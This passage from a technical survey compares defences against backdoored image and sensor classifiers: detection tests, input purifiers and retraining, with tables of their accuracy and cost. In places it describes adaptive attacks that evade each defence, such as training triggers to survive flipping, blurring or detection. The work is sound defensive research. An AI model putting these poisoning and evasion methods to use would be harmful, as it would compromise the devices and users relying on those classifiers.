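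On CIFAR-10, Hou and colleagues compared a patch trigger, a trigger that warps the image, and one that applies spatial transformations such as rotation. As they scaled more layers, a backdoored network's confidence fell on clean images but hardly changed on triggered ones. In a network without a backdoor, confidence fell at about the same rate on both. They report good results against 13 attacks in total.

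### Why triggered inputs tend to stay stable

A network labels a clean image using many features together, so a disturbance that weakens several of them can change the label. A backdoored network has also learned a shortcut from the trigger to the target label, which still works as long as the disturbance leaves the trigger recognisable.

Researchers have tried to make this precise with two theorems. In one, Guo and colleagues model the network as a kernel regression, which averages the training labels and gives more weight to examples similar to the input. They show that a brightened triggered image keeps the target label as the number of poisoned training examples approaches the number of clean ones. Real attackers poison far less data than that. In the *SCALE-UP* experiments, the test still worked when only 0.4% of the training data was poisoned, with an AUC above 0.95 on triggered images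 that fooled the network, so the theorem explains only part of the effect.

Hou and colleagues prove that scaling a normalisation layer can make the network's internal features arbitrarily large and that, beyond a certain size, every input gets the target label. Their proof assumes that the features follow a mixture of normal distributions. As the features grow, clean inputs from other classes switch to the target label, while triggered inputs already have that label and keep it. By the same reasoning, clean inputs from the target class should also keep their label, so this test may raise false alarms on that class too.

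Not every trigger is stable, however. TeCo works because some corruptions break a trigger quickly, and the warping trigger loses much of its effect when the defender adds random noise. A test that looks for unusual stability will miss a triggered input if the disturbance it applies breaks the trigger.

An adaptive attacker can also train a backdoor that lacks this stability. Guo and colleagues trained one to stop working on brightened images, which cut the AUC of SCALE-UP to 0.467, worse than guessing. But this backdoor also stopped working when they added a little random noise, so a defender could disable it with noise.

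Liu and colleagues tried a similar attack on TeCo, training the network to react to corruption in the same way with and without the trigger. For a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, the AUC fell from 0.911 to 0.675 at the lightest setting, but the attack success rate (ASR) also fell, from 95% to 30%. For a trigger that differs from image to image, the AUC fell from 0.868 to 0.591, while the ASR was still 91.7% and clean accuracy (CA) fell only from 92.7% to 89.8%. The researchers stress that the same attack did not defeat TeCo on two other image collections, where the AUC stayed at about 0.91, but the CIFAR-10 result shows that an attacker can evade the test with little loss of ASR or CA.

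### Comparing the results

The TeCo and SCALE-UP papers both use STRIP as a baseline and test several of the same triggers on CIFAR-10. The table gives the AUC for each. The SCALE-UP figures are for the version that needs no clean data.

| Trigger | STRIP, tested with TeCo | TeCo | STRIP, tested with SCALE-UP | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.790 | 0.911 | 0.989 | 0.971 |
| Slight warping of the image | 0.395 | 0.915 | 0.475 | 0.918 |
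| Different pattern in each image | 0.364 | 0.868 | 0.498 | 0.945 |

Both newer tests caught warping and image-specific triggers, while STRIP did no better than chance on them. But on a small patch, STRIP scored 0.989 in one paper and 0.790 in the other. The two groups trained different networks and poisoned different amounts of data, so a difference of a few hundredths between TeCo and SCALE-UP means little. Each group also compared its own method with older ones, so neither comparison is neutral.

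Results also depend on the network's design. TeCo's AUC for the patch trigger fell from 0.911 to 0.682 when Liu and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with MobileViT, a small network for mobile devices that combines convolutions with transformer layers.

A detector with a high AUC can still raise too many false alarms. In one of the adaptive attacks, on traffic signs, TeCo had an AUC of 0.910. At the threshold the researchers used, it missed 8.9% of triggered signs and flagged about 13% of clean ones.

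### Tests with guarantees

None of these tests was published with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. *IDEA* (2026), which presents a detector for AI agents that operate graphical interfaces, reports this for STRIP, TeCo, SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC. Its experiments used split conformal prediction to give every competing method such a limit.

To set a threshold, the defender runs the test on clean inputs that weren't used to design it and ranks them by how suspicious they look. With 199 clean inputs, the device could flag a new input only if it looks more suspicious than the second most suspicious of them. A new clean input is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking, so it has at most a 1% chance of landing in the top two and being flagged by mistake. Gao and colleagues set STRIP's threshold from sorted entropies in nearly the same way.

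The guarantee holds only if new inputs come from the same source as the clean ones. If the test is calibrated on a camera's summer images, false alarms may exceed the limit once it snows. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so a test that never flagged anything would satisfy it. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) instead limits how often its test misses poisoned image-and-caption pairs. To do this, an earlier stage of the method has to find a reference set that behaves like the poisoned pairs.

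A certified detector goes further and states which attacks it is sure to catch. Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *CBD*, give such a guarantee for a test that inspects the whole model before use, not each input. The procedure has four steps:

1. The defender takes one clean image from each of the $K$ classes, adds random noise to it 1,024 times, and records how the network classifies the noisy copies.
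2. This gives the share of copies assigned to each class, for each of the $K$ images. The defender averages these shares over the images and takes the largest average, called the local dominant probability.
3. The defender trains several clean models with the same architecture as the suspect one, called shadow models, on the clean validation set and computes the same number for each.
4. The test raises an alarm if the suspect model's number is higher than nearly all of the others.

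Suppose a network has four classes. If noisy copies always keep their image's class, each class receives an average share of 0.25. If a backdoor targets class 4 and 40% of the noisy copies from each of the other classes end up there, the average for class 4 rises to $(0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1)/4 = 0.55$. This happens when a faint trigger works even in noisy images, because the network then also assigns the target label to images near a triggered one, including clean images with some noise.

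Xiang and colleagues prove that the test will detect a backdoor if

$$\Delta < \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(1 - s) - \Phi^{-1}(1 - \pi)\right)$$

$\Delta$ is the largest change the trigger makes to any of the $K$ images, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. The noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and $s$ is the alarm threshold taken from the shadow models. The trigger's robustness, $\pi$, is the lowest share, across the images, of noisy triggered copies that still get the target label. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A trigger is therefore easier to certify if it is fainter and more resistant to noise.

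Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the trigger survives noise 95% of the time. With $\sigma = 1.15$, the value the researchers chose for traffic signs, the limit on $\Delta$ is $1.15 \times (0 + 1.645) = 1.89$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning a three-by-three-pixel square in a colour image from black to white changes the image by 5.2, which exceeds that limit. A visible sticker would usually fall outside the guarantee.

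In experiments on traffic signs, CBD detected all backdoors that used random triggers with a change of at most 0.75, and certified 98% of them. For ordinary patches on the same signs, it detected 90% at the most sensitive setting but certified only 15%. Because a defender doesn't know the trigger's size or robustness, a passed inspection rules out only backdoors within the certified range. The proof doesn't cover backdoors with several triggers or target labels, and the test could not detect the warping trigger at all.

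CBD's limit on false alarms is also fairly loose at its more sensitive settings, which discard the highest shadow values as outliers. If the defender discards the highest fifth and uses a 5% significance level, the limit approaches $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2$, or 24%, as the number of shadow models grows. On CIFAR-10, the researchers measured a 25% false alarm rate at this setting.

The main experiments used 50 or 100 shadow models per image collection. Detection stayed similar in most cases with only ten, but training even ten networks calls for an edge server rather than a thin device. The defender would have to train them only once for each model.

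### Sensor readings instead of images

Many sensors produce sequences of numbers, and a network may forecast the next values instead of choosing a label. *TIMEGUARD* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adapted three of the runtime tests to such networks. The experiments used readings from road traffic, weather stations and electricity transformers. The trigger was either a fixed random pattern or BackTime, which varies with the input. The table shows the AUC, averaged over three forecasting networks, and the time for 200 inputs.

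| Readings | Test | Fixed trigger | BackTime | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | STRIP | 0.518 | 0.501 | 278.3 |
| Road traffic | TeCo | 0.563 | 0.478 | 38.4 |
| Road traffic | IBD-PSC | 0.364 | 0.486 | 9.9 |
| Weather | STRIP | 0.300 | 0.497 | 198.5 |
| Weather | TeCo | 0.581 | 0.547 | 25.4 |
| Weather | IBD-PSC | 0.317 | 0.390 | 9.8 |
| Transformers | STRIP | 0.490 | 0.477 | 205.5 |
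| Transformers | TeCo | 0.614 | 0.524 | 25.4 |
| Transformers | IBD-PSC | 0.378 | 0.486 | 9.7 |

Without any test, the networks took about 2.3 to 2.5 seconds. STRIP therefore made forecasting on road traffic about 110 times slower and detected almost nothing. The best result in the table, TeCo's 0.614, is still too weak to use.

The scores well below 0.5 suggest that the underlying assumption can be wrong for forecasts. Against the fixed trigger, IBD-PSC consistently rated triggered inputs as less suspicious than clean ones, which means the triggered inputs were less stable. Reversing the rule would raise IBD-PSC's AUC to at most 0.68, and a defender with no triggered inputs could not tell that the rule needed reversing.

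Nguyen and colleagues explain why several defences that are applied during training also fail on forecasts. In their main setting, the attacker alters only 30% of the channels (the separate streams of readings that go into the network), so a score computed over the whole input mostly reflects the untouched channels. The same problem could weaken the runtime tests.

The attacker's target may also matter. In these attacks, the false forecast is a fixed shape added to the last reading before the trigger, so it changes with the input. STRIP failed against the all-to-all attack on digits for a similar reason, because the model's answer did not stay the same when the rest of the input changed.

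These results may not apply to networks that classify sensor data, such as those in activity trackers and voice controls, because these networks return a label that a trigger can force. STRIP did much better on spoken digits than any test did on these forecasts.

The disturbances would still need redesigning, because several make sense only for images. Fog, for example, has no obvious counterpart in accelerometer data. Multiplying a vibration signal by 11 could also make a healthy machine look faulty, so a changed label would be weak evidence of whether the original signal carried a trigger.

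## Removing the trigger from the input before classification

Input purification changes every input before classification, in a way that should stop a trigger from working while leaving the rest of the input recognisable. The network then returns a label for every input, and the defender never has to decide which ones carried a trigger. If a device rejects suspicious inputs instead, it has no label for them. For example, a traffic camera that rejects a photograph of a sign avoids the attacker's label but still hasn't classified the sign.

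Purification also changes clean inputs, which usually lowers accuracy somewhat. If one camera frame in 10,000 contains a trigger, a purifier that lowers clean accuracy (CA) from 95% to 90% causes about 500 extra errors for each attack it could prevent. A low attack success rate (ASR) is not enough to justify these errors, because a purifier can lower ASR just by ruining the image. Several papers therefore also report triggered accuracy, the share of triggered inputs classified correctly.

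### Flipping and shrinking the image

Many backdoors respond only to a trigger in the right place, and the purifiers that need the least computation exploit this. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor whose trigger was a three-by-three-pixel black and grey square in the bottom right corner of CIFAR-10 photographs. When they moved the square by two or three pixels, the attack success rate fell from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the grey pixels also reduced it sharply, but brightening them made little difference. The training images showed the trigger in only one position and one shade, so the network did not have to learn a more general rule.

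A defender who doesn't know where the trigger is can still move it by transforming the whole image. Li and colleagues tried two transformations. One mirrors the image from left to right. The other, ShrinkPad, shrinks the image by a few pixels and places it at a random position on a black background of the original size. The table shows their results for one network design, with ShrinkPad set to four pixels.

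| Trigger | CA, no defence | ASR, no defence | CA, flipped | ASR, flipped | CA, ShrinkPad | ASR, ShrinkPad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 91.9% | 100% | 91.0% | 1.1% | 87.6% | 1.6% |
| Semi-transparent pattern | 91.5% | 100% | 91.1% | 0.9% | 88.3% | 1.8% |
| Symmetric pattern, images correctly labelled in training | 91.3% | 95.6% | 90.5% | 95.7% | 87.5% | 3.7% |

Flipping did not affect the symmetric trigger, which looks the same in a mirror. Flipping is also unsuitable for some tasks, since it turns a "keep left" sign into a "keep right" sign. ShrinkPad worked on all three triggers but reduced accuracy by three to four percentage points. At a gentler setting of two pixels, the patch still had an ASR of 22.7%.

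An attacker can defeat both transformations by randomly flipping and shrinking the triggered images during training. When Li and colleagues did this, the ASR for the patch stayed at 100% under either defence. Attackers who want a physical trigger have to do something similar, because a sticker's size and position in the frame change with the camera's distance. The researchers printed some triggered images and photographed them from near and far. The ordinary backdoor failed on these photographs, while the one trained on transformed images worked on all of them. ShrinkPad is therefore weakest against physical triggers, which matter most for cameras. Shi, Du and colleagues retested it on traffic signs in *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification* (2023) and found that a backdoor trained on transformed images still had an ASR of 100%.

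Published measurements of ShrinkPad's effect on accuracy vary widely. *Mask and Restore* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports a clean accuracy of 97.5% on German traffic signs with four pixels of padding and 92.8% with eight. Shi and colleagues got between 76.8% and 97.4%, depending on the backdoor. *Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026) reports an average of 8.2% for networks that were about 93% accurate without a defence. Different settings and training procedures could explain a moderate gap, but 8.2% is low enough to suggest that ShrinkPad was badly configured in that comparison.

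### Shrinking, re-enlarging and filtering

Padding keeps the image small, which probably accounts for some of the lost accuracy. Miah and Bi instead restore the original size with a super-resolution network, which fills in plausible detail when it enlarges an image. They first compared ten pairs of damage and repair, such as blurring and sharpening, on 100 photographs and five backdoors. Shrinking and re-enlarging reduced the ASR most. Their method, Lite-BD, works as follows:

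1. The device classifies the image and notes the label.
2. It shrinks the image by a random factor, enlarges it with the super-resolution network and classifies the result. If the label has changed, the device keeps the new label.
3. Otherwise, it splits the image into frequency bands, from smooth variation to fine detail. It removes one band at a time and classifies each result.
4. If removing a band changes the label, the device uses that version of the image, after sharpening its edges. If several bands do so, it picks the highest, because removing fine detail does the least harm to the content.
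5. If the label never changes, the device treats the image as clean and keeps the original label.

Lite-BD needs only predicted labels and no clean data. STRIP and similar tests treat a label that stays the same when the input is disturbed as a sign of a trigger, whereas Lite-BD treats a changed label as a sign that a trigger was present and has been removed. If the network already classified a clean image correctly, any label change is an error, and each extra band adds another chance of error.

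The table gives averages over ten backdoors for the version that uses the super-resolution network Real-ESRGAN.

| Images | CA before | CA after | ASR after | Triggered accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 93.3% | 88.2% | 7.2% | 82.1% | 0.05 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 93.7% | 73.4% | 11.3% | 64.2% | 0.07 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 93.3% | 82.6% | 20.0% | 68.0% | 0.09 |

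Individual results differ widely from the averages. On traffic signs, the ASR was still 54.4% for a simple patch but zero for a smooth pattern spread over the whole image. The frequency stage helps mainly against such spread-out triggers. In a test on 1,000 photographs, the smooth pattern had an ASR of 94.4% after shrinking and enlarging alone, and 11.1% when the frequency stage was added. The main results give 1.6% for the same trigger and dataset. Sampling error in a test of 1,000 images would not explain this gap, so the settings probably differed.

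Miah and Bi also tested Lite-BD on MobileNetV1, a compact network for phones. Against SIG, a trigger that adds faint stripes to the image, Lite-BD reduced the attack success rate to 0.4%, but the network classified only 26.2% of triggered images correctly.

Lite-BD took 0.05 seconds per image, which was 34 times faster than the diffusion method described below. However, Miah and Bi do not name the hardware they used. A super-resolution network can be much larger than the classifier on a small device, so these times may not apply to such devices.

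### Masking and restoring suspicious patches

Transforming the whole image damages content outside the trigger. BDMAE, a method by Sun and colleagues, is designed to replace only the trigger. It uses a masked autoencoder, a network trained on ordinary photographs to fill in missing parts of an image. The autoencoder divides the image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches and can often reconstruct the content with three quarters of them hidden. A trigger is unrelated to the surrounding content, so the reconstruction is unlikely to include it.

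BDMAE finds the trigger by hiding random patches and comparing the reconstructions with the original. It scores each patch on how much the reconstruction differs there and on how often hiding it changes the predicted label. The first score works better for large, complex triggers and the second for small ones. The method then refines the scores over ten rounds, favouring groups of neighbouring patches because most visible triggers are in one piece. Finally, it replaces the most suspicious patches, up to a quarter of the image, and classifies the result.

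The method uses only predicted labels and needs no clean data from the defender. But with the published settings, processing one image takes about 50 runs of the autoencoder and nearly as many of the classifier.

On traffic signs with small visible triggers, the larger of two autoencoders lowered CA only from 98.5% to 98.4%, and triggered accuracy was 96.0%. Results were worse on larger photographs with more classes. With 100 classes, CA fell from 82.3% to 69.5%, below the triggered accuracy of 73.9%. CA may have been lower than triggered accuracy because the search concentrates the masks around a trigger if there is one, but on a clean image hides parts of the object that determine the label. CA fell by a similar amount, from 82.7% to 69.8%, on a network with the same 100 classes and no backdoor.

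BDMAE assumes that the trigger occupies a small area of the image, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. It is less reliable when the trigger is split into scattered fragments. Against triggers made of coloured curves that differ from image to image, the attack success rate (ASR) was 13.0% on photographs and 27.4% on traffic signs with the larger autoencoder. When Shi and colleagues blended a faint pattern into the whole image, BDMAE left the ASR at 99.88%, because no small set of patches contained the trigger.

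### Rebuilding the image with a diffusion model

Shi and colleagues designed their method, ZIP, to handle spread-out triggers as well. ZIP blurs the image to destroy the trigger, then restores the lost detail with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by starting from random noise and removing a little at each step. Without guidance, the model would generate a different image, so ZIP guides it with the blurred copy.

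Let $A$ be the blur, which replaces each block of pixels by its average, and $A^{\dagger}$ the operation that spreads this average back over the block. Any image $x$ is then the sum of two parts:

$$x = A^{\dagger}A\,x + (I - A^{\dagger}A)\,x$$

An image can be split into the content that remains after blurring and the fine detail that blurring removes. If a block has the pixel values 10, 20, 30 and 40, its average is 25, so the first part is 25 for every pixel and the second is −15, −5, 5 and 15. At each step, ZIP steers the average towards 25, and the diffusion model generates the differences. The guidance weakens towards the end, when the generated image already resembles the original.

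Any part of the trigger that changes the block averages stays in the image. ZIP therefore works best if the trigger consists mostly of fine detail and looks unlike anything in the diffusion model's training photographs. ZIP needs no clean images from the task and only queries the classifier, but the defender must have a suitable diffusion model.

| Images | CA before | CA after | ASR after | Triggered accuracy |
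|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 82.6% | 77.2% | 5.9% | 72.5% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 96.7% | 95.8% | 7.1% | 90.7% |
| Larger photographs (Imagenette) | 87.3% | 84.2% | 8.9% | 83.0% |

These figures are averages over three triggers, which are a patch, a blended pattern and a patch trained to survive transformations. The ASR for traffic signs is inflated because Shi and colleagues include signs that really belong to the target class, about 5.7% of the total. Most of the remaining 7.1% ASR is therefore probably correct classifications.

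The results for larger photographs are somewhat optimistic for another reason, which is that they use a different blur for each trigger, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't choose the best blur for it. The published figure for the patch comes from a light blur, and the figure for the blended pattern comes from a stronger one. With the light blur, the blended pattern would have kept an ASR of 26.1%.

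Later tests found triggers that ZIP does not remove. Miah and Bi used a six-by-six-pixel patch on CIFAR-10, and the ASR remained 100%. They suggest that the diffusion model reconstructs a patch of that size, and a large patch also changes many block averages. Attackers can also prepare for ZIP by training the backdoor on triggered images that have already gone through it. Shi and colleagues did this with a version of ZIP that blurs images and converts them to grey. Against the same version, the ASR was 79.9% for the patch and 75.2% for the blended pattern. These figures fell to 18.5% and 28.8% when the defender used only the blur, so varying the transformation gives some protection.

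ZIP is slow on single images. On CIFAR-10, purifying and classifying one image took 2.32 seconds, compared with 0.036 seconds for classification alone. Tiling 64 small images into one large one cut this to about 0.07 seconds per image, but a doorbell camera would have to wait for 64 frames. Shi and colleagues also suggest running a quick detector first and purifying only the images it flags. This cut the average time to about 0.06 seconds and would leave most clean images unaltered, but any trigger the detector misses would reach the classifier.

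### Projecting the input onto clean data

A defender with some clean data can describe what normal inputs look like and remove whatever does not fit. Javaheripi, Samragh and colleagues (2020), in *CLEANN*, do this with a dictionary, a collection of typical patterns taken from clean inputs. They approximate each new input by a sum of only a few patterns:

$$\min_{v}\ \lVert x - Dv \rVert_2 \quad \text{with at most } s \text{ non-zero entries in } v$$

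The columns of $D$ are the patterns, and $v$ holds the amount of each. The test on incoming images uses a dictionary of 1,000 patterns and allows five per patch. A few patterns usually reproduce a clean patch well but leave a large error on a trigger, which is not in the dictionary.

CLEANN tries to remove triggers in two steps. It first converts small patches of the image into frequencies, approximates them, and blanks out patches where the approximation has a large error. This step targets digitally designed triggers, which often have unusually strong fine detail. CLEANN then approximates the features in the network's second-to-last layer in a similar way and passes the approximation to the final layer. The second step can catch stickers and other physical triggers whose frequencies look normal. It can also restore the correct label, because the approximation keeps the parts of the features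 that resemble clean data.

Setup requires white-box access and 430 to 2,622 unlabelled clean images, depending on the dataset, but no retraining. Preparation took 11 seconds for traffic signs and 51 seconds for faces on a server graphics card.

| Images and trigger | ASR before | ASR after | CA lost (points) | Correct labels recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, square | 100% | 0% | 0.1 | 98.7% |
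| Traffic signs, square | 99.4% | 0% | 0.0 | 94.7% |
| Traffic signs, Firefox logo | 99.8% | 1.7% | 0.4 | 83.5% |
| Faces, square | 93.5% | 0% | 0.8 | 70.1% |
| Faces, watermark | 58.6% | 0% | 2.0 | 41.4% |

An attack counts as successful here only if neither step flags the input and the network returns the target label. The zeros therefore reflect detection and purification together, and the published decision procedure discards flagged inputs. The last column is more relevant to an owner who wants an answer for every input. For faces with a square, 70.1% is close to the best possible, since the network was only 74.9% accurate on clean faces. The watermark covers much of the face, so some of the correct labels may be impossible to recover.

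Javaheripi and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the probability of a false alarm in an image. If each patch independently has a probability $p$ of a false alarm, the limit for an image with $n$ patches is $1-(1-p)^n$. The thresholds they list appear to be values of $p$. At $p = 0.0005$, the limit is about 3% for a small traffic sign with 64 patches and 32% for a face photograph with 784. Merging neighbouring flagged patches and removing isolated ones should lower the actual rate, and the small losses in CA suggest that it does.

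The hardware tests used the traffic-sign network and one image at a time. Throughput ranged from 11 images per second on the processor of a Jetson TX2, a small board for embedded systems, to 28 on a server graphics card. Finding the few best patterns took most of the time. This search handles patterns one after another, so a graphics card, which is built for parallel work, speeds it up only a little.

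The researchers therefore designed circuits for a Xilinx VCU108 development board, which carries an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture. The circuits ran the pattern search up to 10 times faster than the general-purpose processors and up to 18 times faster than the graphics processors. Javaheripi and colleagues claim the circuits do orders of magnitude more work per watt than ordinary hardware. But they report energy efficiency only relative to a server graphics card, and their power figure comes from design software, so a device maker can't calculate battery life from these figures.

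CLEANN's tests cover only patches and watermarks that force one label on any image. A trigger that warps the image or consists of ordinary content might fit the dictionary well enough to get past the defense.

### Changing what the labels mean

Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *REFINE*, argue that purifiers face a built-in trade-off between removing the trigger and preserving accuracy. In their tests, increasing the padding in ShrinkPad or the share of hidden patches in BDMAE lowered both ASR and CA. The defender doesn't know which features belong to the trigger, so a transformation strong enough to remove it also removes features that the network needs.

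Their theorem makes part of this precise. Let $F(x)$ be the class probabilities for an input, $\tilde{x}$ the transformed input and $K$ the number of classes. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert F(x) - F(\tilde{x}) \rVert_2 \le 2\alpha\sqrt{K}\; W_1(\mu, \tilde{\mu})$$

$W_1$ measures the distance between the distributions of the network's internal features before and after the transformation, and $\alpha$ depends on how closely the transformed input follows the original. If the features hardly change, the predictions hardly change either, and a triggered input keeps the target label. Because this is only an upper limit on the change in predictions, it shows that a purifier has to change the features, but not that changing them more will disable a trigger.

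REFINE can change input images heavily because it gives the classifier's outputs new meanings. The defender randomly shuffles the labels so that every label changes position, then trains a second network to transform each image before it reaches the classifier. If the shuffle makes the output "truck" stand for "dog", the second network must learn to turn photographs of dogs into images that the classifier calls trucks. These images need not look like dogs, so the second network can discard almost everything in the original, including the trigger. The defender leaves the classifier unchanged and uses its predictions on unlabelled clean images as the training labels.

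On CIFAR-10, REFINE reduced the ASR to between 0.8% and 1.7% across seven backdoors and lowered CA by at most three points. On a set of larger photographs, the ASR was at most 2.7%. Chen and colleagues' table shows that CA on these photographs rose for only three of the seven backdoors and fell by 4.5 points for one, although they write that it improved.

The shuffle also lowers the ASR without cleaning the input. If a trigger survives the new network and forces the output "cat", the shuffle changes "cat" to some other label. The attack then counts as a failure even though the answer is wrong. REFINE trained without the shuffle had an ASR above 60% for six of the seven backdoors, and with the shuffle the ASR was below 2%. Some of that difference may come from this relabelling. Triggered accuracy would show how much, but the main results give only CA and ASR.

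The same effect makes REFINE hard for an attacker to prepare for. Ten labels can be shuffled in more than 1.3 million ways that leave none in place, and the attacker doesn't know which one the defender chose. Chen and colleagues trained a backdoor against a simulated copy of REFINE that had its own shuffle, and the real defence still cut the ASR to about 1%.

REFINE needs far more clean data than the few hundred examples a device owner might have. CA was 91.2% with all of CIFAR-10 as unlabelled data, but fell to 83.9% with a fifth of it, which is still thousands of images. Images from a related collection with the same classes gave 88.4%, so the data need not match exactly.

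Training the new network requires white-box access. For models that return only class probabilities, Chen and colleagues first train a copy on the original's outputs for clean images, then build the defence around the copy. This kept the ASR below 4% and lowered CA by two to four percentage points. In six of seven cases, though, the copy had an ASR below 5% even without the defence and was nearly as accurate as the original, so a defender could often just use the copy instead. The exception was the warping trigger, whose backdoor transferred to the copy almost intact.

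### Comparing the methods

Chen and colleagues tested four of these purifiers against the same backdoors on CIFAR-10. The table shows the ASR after purification, with the average CA in the last row. Without a defence, the average CA was 91.9%.

| Trigger | ShrinkPad | BDMAE | ZIP | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 13.4% | 3.2% | 19.1% | 0.8% |
| Blended picture | 5.9% | 84.8% | 3.7% | 1.7% |
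| Slight warping | 34.8% | 99.9% | 7.6% | 1.0% |
| Patch trained to survive transformations | 13.7% | 3.8% | 25.2% | 1.7% |
| Transformation of the whole image | 100% | 100% | 98.9% | 1.2% |
| Patch, images correctly labelled in training | 9.6% | 4.6% | 90.1% | 0.8% |
| Patch designed to hide among clean features | 9.3% | 10.3% | 78.5% | 0.8% |
| Average CA | 85.6% | 90.0% | 81.4% | 90.5% |

BDMAE did well against most patches but failed against every trigger that covers the whole image, as expected from its assumption. The transformation trigger, such as a rotation, defeated all three older methods because a rotated image contains no foreign pattern to erase and a faithful restoration keeps the rotation. REFINE had the best results, but its developers ran the comparison, and the relabelling of triggered images may make those results look better than they are.

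The next table compares what each method requires. The CA and ASR figures for ShrinkPad, BDMAE, ZIP and REFINE are averages from the comparison above. The figures for Lite-BD and CLEANN come from their developers' tests, which used other backdoors and, for CLEANN, other images as well.

| Method | Access | Clean data | CA lost (points) | ASR left | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShrinkPad | Predicted labels | None | 6.2 | 26.7% | One resize and one classification |
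| Lite-BD | Predicted labels | None | 5.1 | 7.2% | 0.05 s |
| BDMAE | Predicted labels | None | 1.9 | 43.8% | 0.21 s, in batches of 64 |
| ZIP | Predicted labels | None | 10.5 | 46.2% | 2.3 s alone, 0.07 s in tiles of 64 |
| CLEANN | White-box | 430 to 2,622 unlabelled images | 0 to 2.0 | 0% to 1.7% | 0.04 to 0.09 s |
| REFINE | White-box, or class probabilities | Thousands of unlabelled images | 1.4 | 1.1% | 0.0006 s in bulk, after 37 minutes of training |

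CLEANN is the only one of the six methods timed on a device board, the Jetson TX2, which is still far more powerful than most thin devices. REFINE was timed on an RTX 3090, a desktop graphics card, where it processed 10,000 images in 6.31 seconds. An edge server could do the training, but the device would still have to run a second network on every input. ShrinkPad is the only method that clearly fits a thin device, since it adds little more than a resize.

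All of these results are for images. The autoencoder, super-resolution and diffusion models were trained on photographs and cannot be used directly on vibration or motion data. CLEANN's dictionary and REFINE's input network could in principle be trained on clean sensor readings, but the published experiments do not test this.

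## Learning the trigger from captured inputs and retraining the model

A purifier has to alter every input for as long as the device is in use. A defender who knows what the trigger looks like can repair the model instead, by retraining it on triggered inputs with their correct labels until the trigger loses its effect. Researchers call this unlearning. The hard part is getting triggered inputs, and Veldanda and colleagues take them from the stream of inputs that the deployed model receives. Their defence, NNoculation, has four stages:

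1. Before deployment, the defender partly repairs the suspect model by retraining a copy on clean images with random noise.
2. The device runs the suspect model and the repaired copy on every input, and stores the inputs on which they disagree.
3. The defender trains a generator, a network that outputs images, to turn clean images into images that resemble the stored ones.
4. The defender runs the clean validation set through the generator, gives the results their correct labels and retrains both models on them.

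The device then runs the retrained pair and starts collecting again. The defender needs white-box access, but doesn't need to know the trigger's size, shape or position, or the target label.

### A partial repair with random noise

In the first stage, the defender replaces between 10% and 60% of the pixels in each clean image with random values centred on mid-grey. The defender then retrains the model on both the noisy and the original images. This is meant to make the model rely on whatever parts of the image remain intact, and the noise may by chance disturb some aspect of the trigger. The defender also raises the learning rate, so that each training step changes the parameters more, to push the model away from the behaviour the attacker trained into it.

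More noise and a higher learning rate both weaken the backdoor, but they also reduce accuracy. The defender therefore sets a limit on the loss of clean accuracy (CA), which was three percentage points in the experiments, and tries a grid of settings. Among the networks within the limit, the defender keeps those with the highest learning rate and then picks the one with the most noise. Choosing the settings this way requires only clean images.

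For the traffic-sign network with the image-filter trigger, CA on the validation images was 91.34%, so the limit was 88.34%. At four times the original learning rate, only the network with 60% noise passed, at 88.46%. The networks with 50% and 30% noise reached 87.06% and 85.3%. Accuracy did not fall steadily as noise increased, so the choice depends partly on luck.

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) after this stage, with and without each ingredient.

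| Retraining | Sunglasses | Lipstick | Post-it note |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.98% | 91.51% | 99.82% |
| Clean images, original learning rate | 98.14% | 89.91% | 98.34% |
| Clean images, raised learning rate | 75.29% | 74.49% | 36.79% |
| Noisy images, original learning rate | 71.71% | 24.3% | 38.73% |
| Noisy images, raised learning rate | 35.22% | 32.34% | 13.37% |

Ordinary retraining had almost no effect on these backdoors. The combination worked best on two of the three, but noise alone worked better on the lipstick backdoor. The first stage also worked when the researchers varied how the attacker had trained the sunglasses and Post-it backdoors, lowering the attack success rate by 66 to 100 percentage points across six variants.

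An attacker who expects this stage can add noise to the training images too. When Veldanda and colleagues did so, the ASR after the first stage rose from 4.4% to 25.5% for a trigger that combines a red square and a yellow triangle, but fell for most of the other triggers. After the last stage, every ASR they reported was at most 3.5%. They leave stronger adaptive attacks to future work, so they report no results for a backdoor trained to survive retraining at a high learning rate.

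### Collecting the inputs on which two models disagree

The device always returns the repaired copy's label and uses the suspect model only to identify which inputs to store. This requires running both networks on every input, but a clean input quarantined by mistake still gets a label.

How useful the quarantine set is depends on how many of its images carry the trigger. Let $p$ be the share of incoming images that are triggered, $q_t$ the share of triggered images on which the models disagree, and $q_c$ the same share for clean images. The triggered share of the quarantine set is

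$$\frac{p\,q_t}{p\,q_t + (1-p)\,q_c}$$

The paper does not report the two disagreement rates, but its other results bound them. In the sunglasses case, the suspect model gave the target label to 99.98% of triggered faces and the repaired copy gave it to 35.22%, so $q_t$ is about 0.65. CA was 97.89% for one model and 94.18% for the other, so they disagree on at least 3.7% of clean faces ($q_c$). The next table uses these values, and its results are upper limits because $q_c$ may be higher.

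| Triggered share of the stream | Triggered share of the quarantine set | Triggered images among 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 81% | 163 |
| 4% | 42% | 84 |
| 1% | 15% | 30 |
| 0.01% | 0.17% | 0.35 |

If one frame in 10,000 were triggered, a set of 200 images would most likely contain no triggered images. Waiting for a larger set would add some, but images without the trigger would still outnumber them by almost 600 to one.

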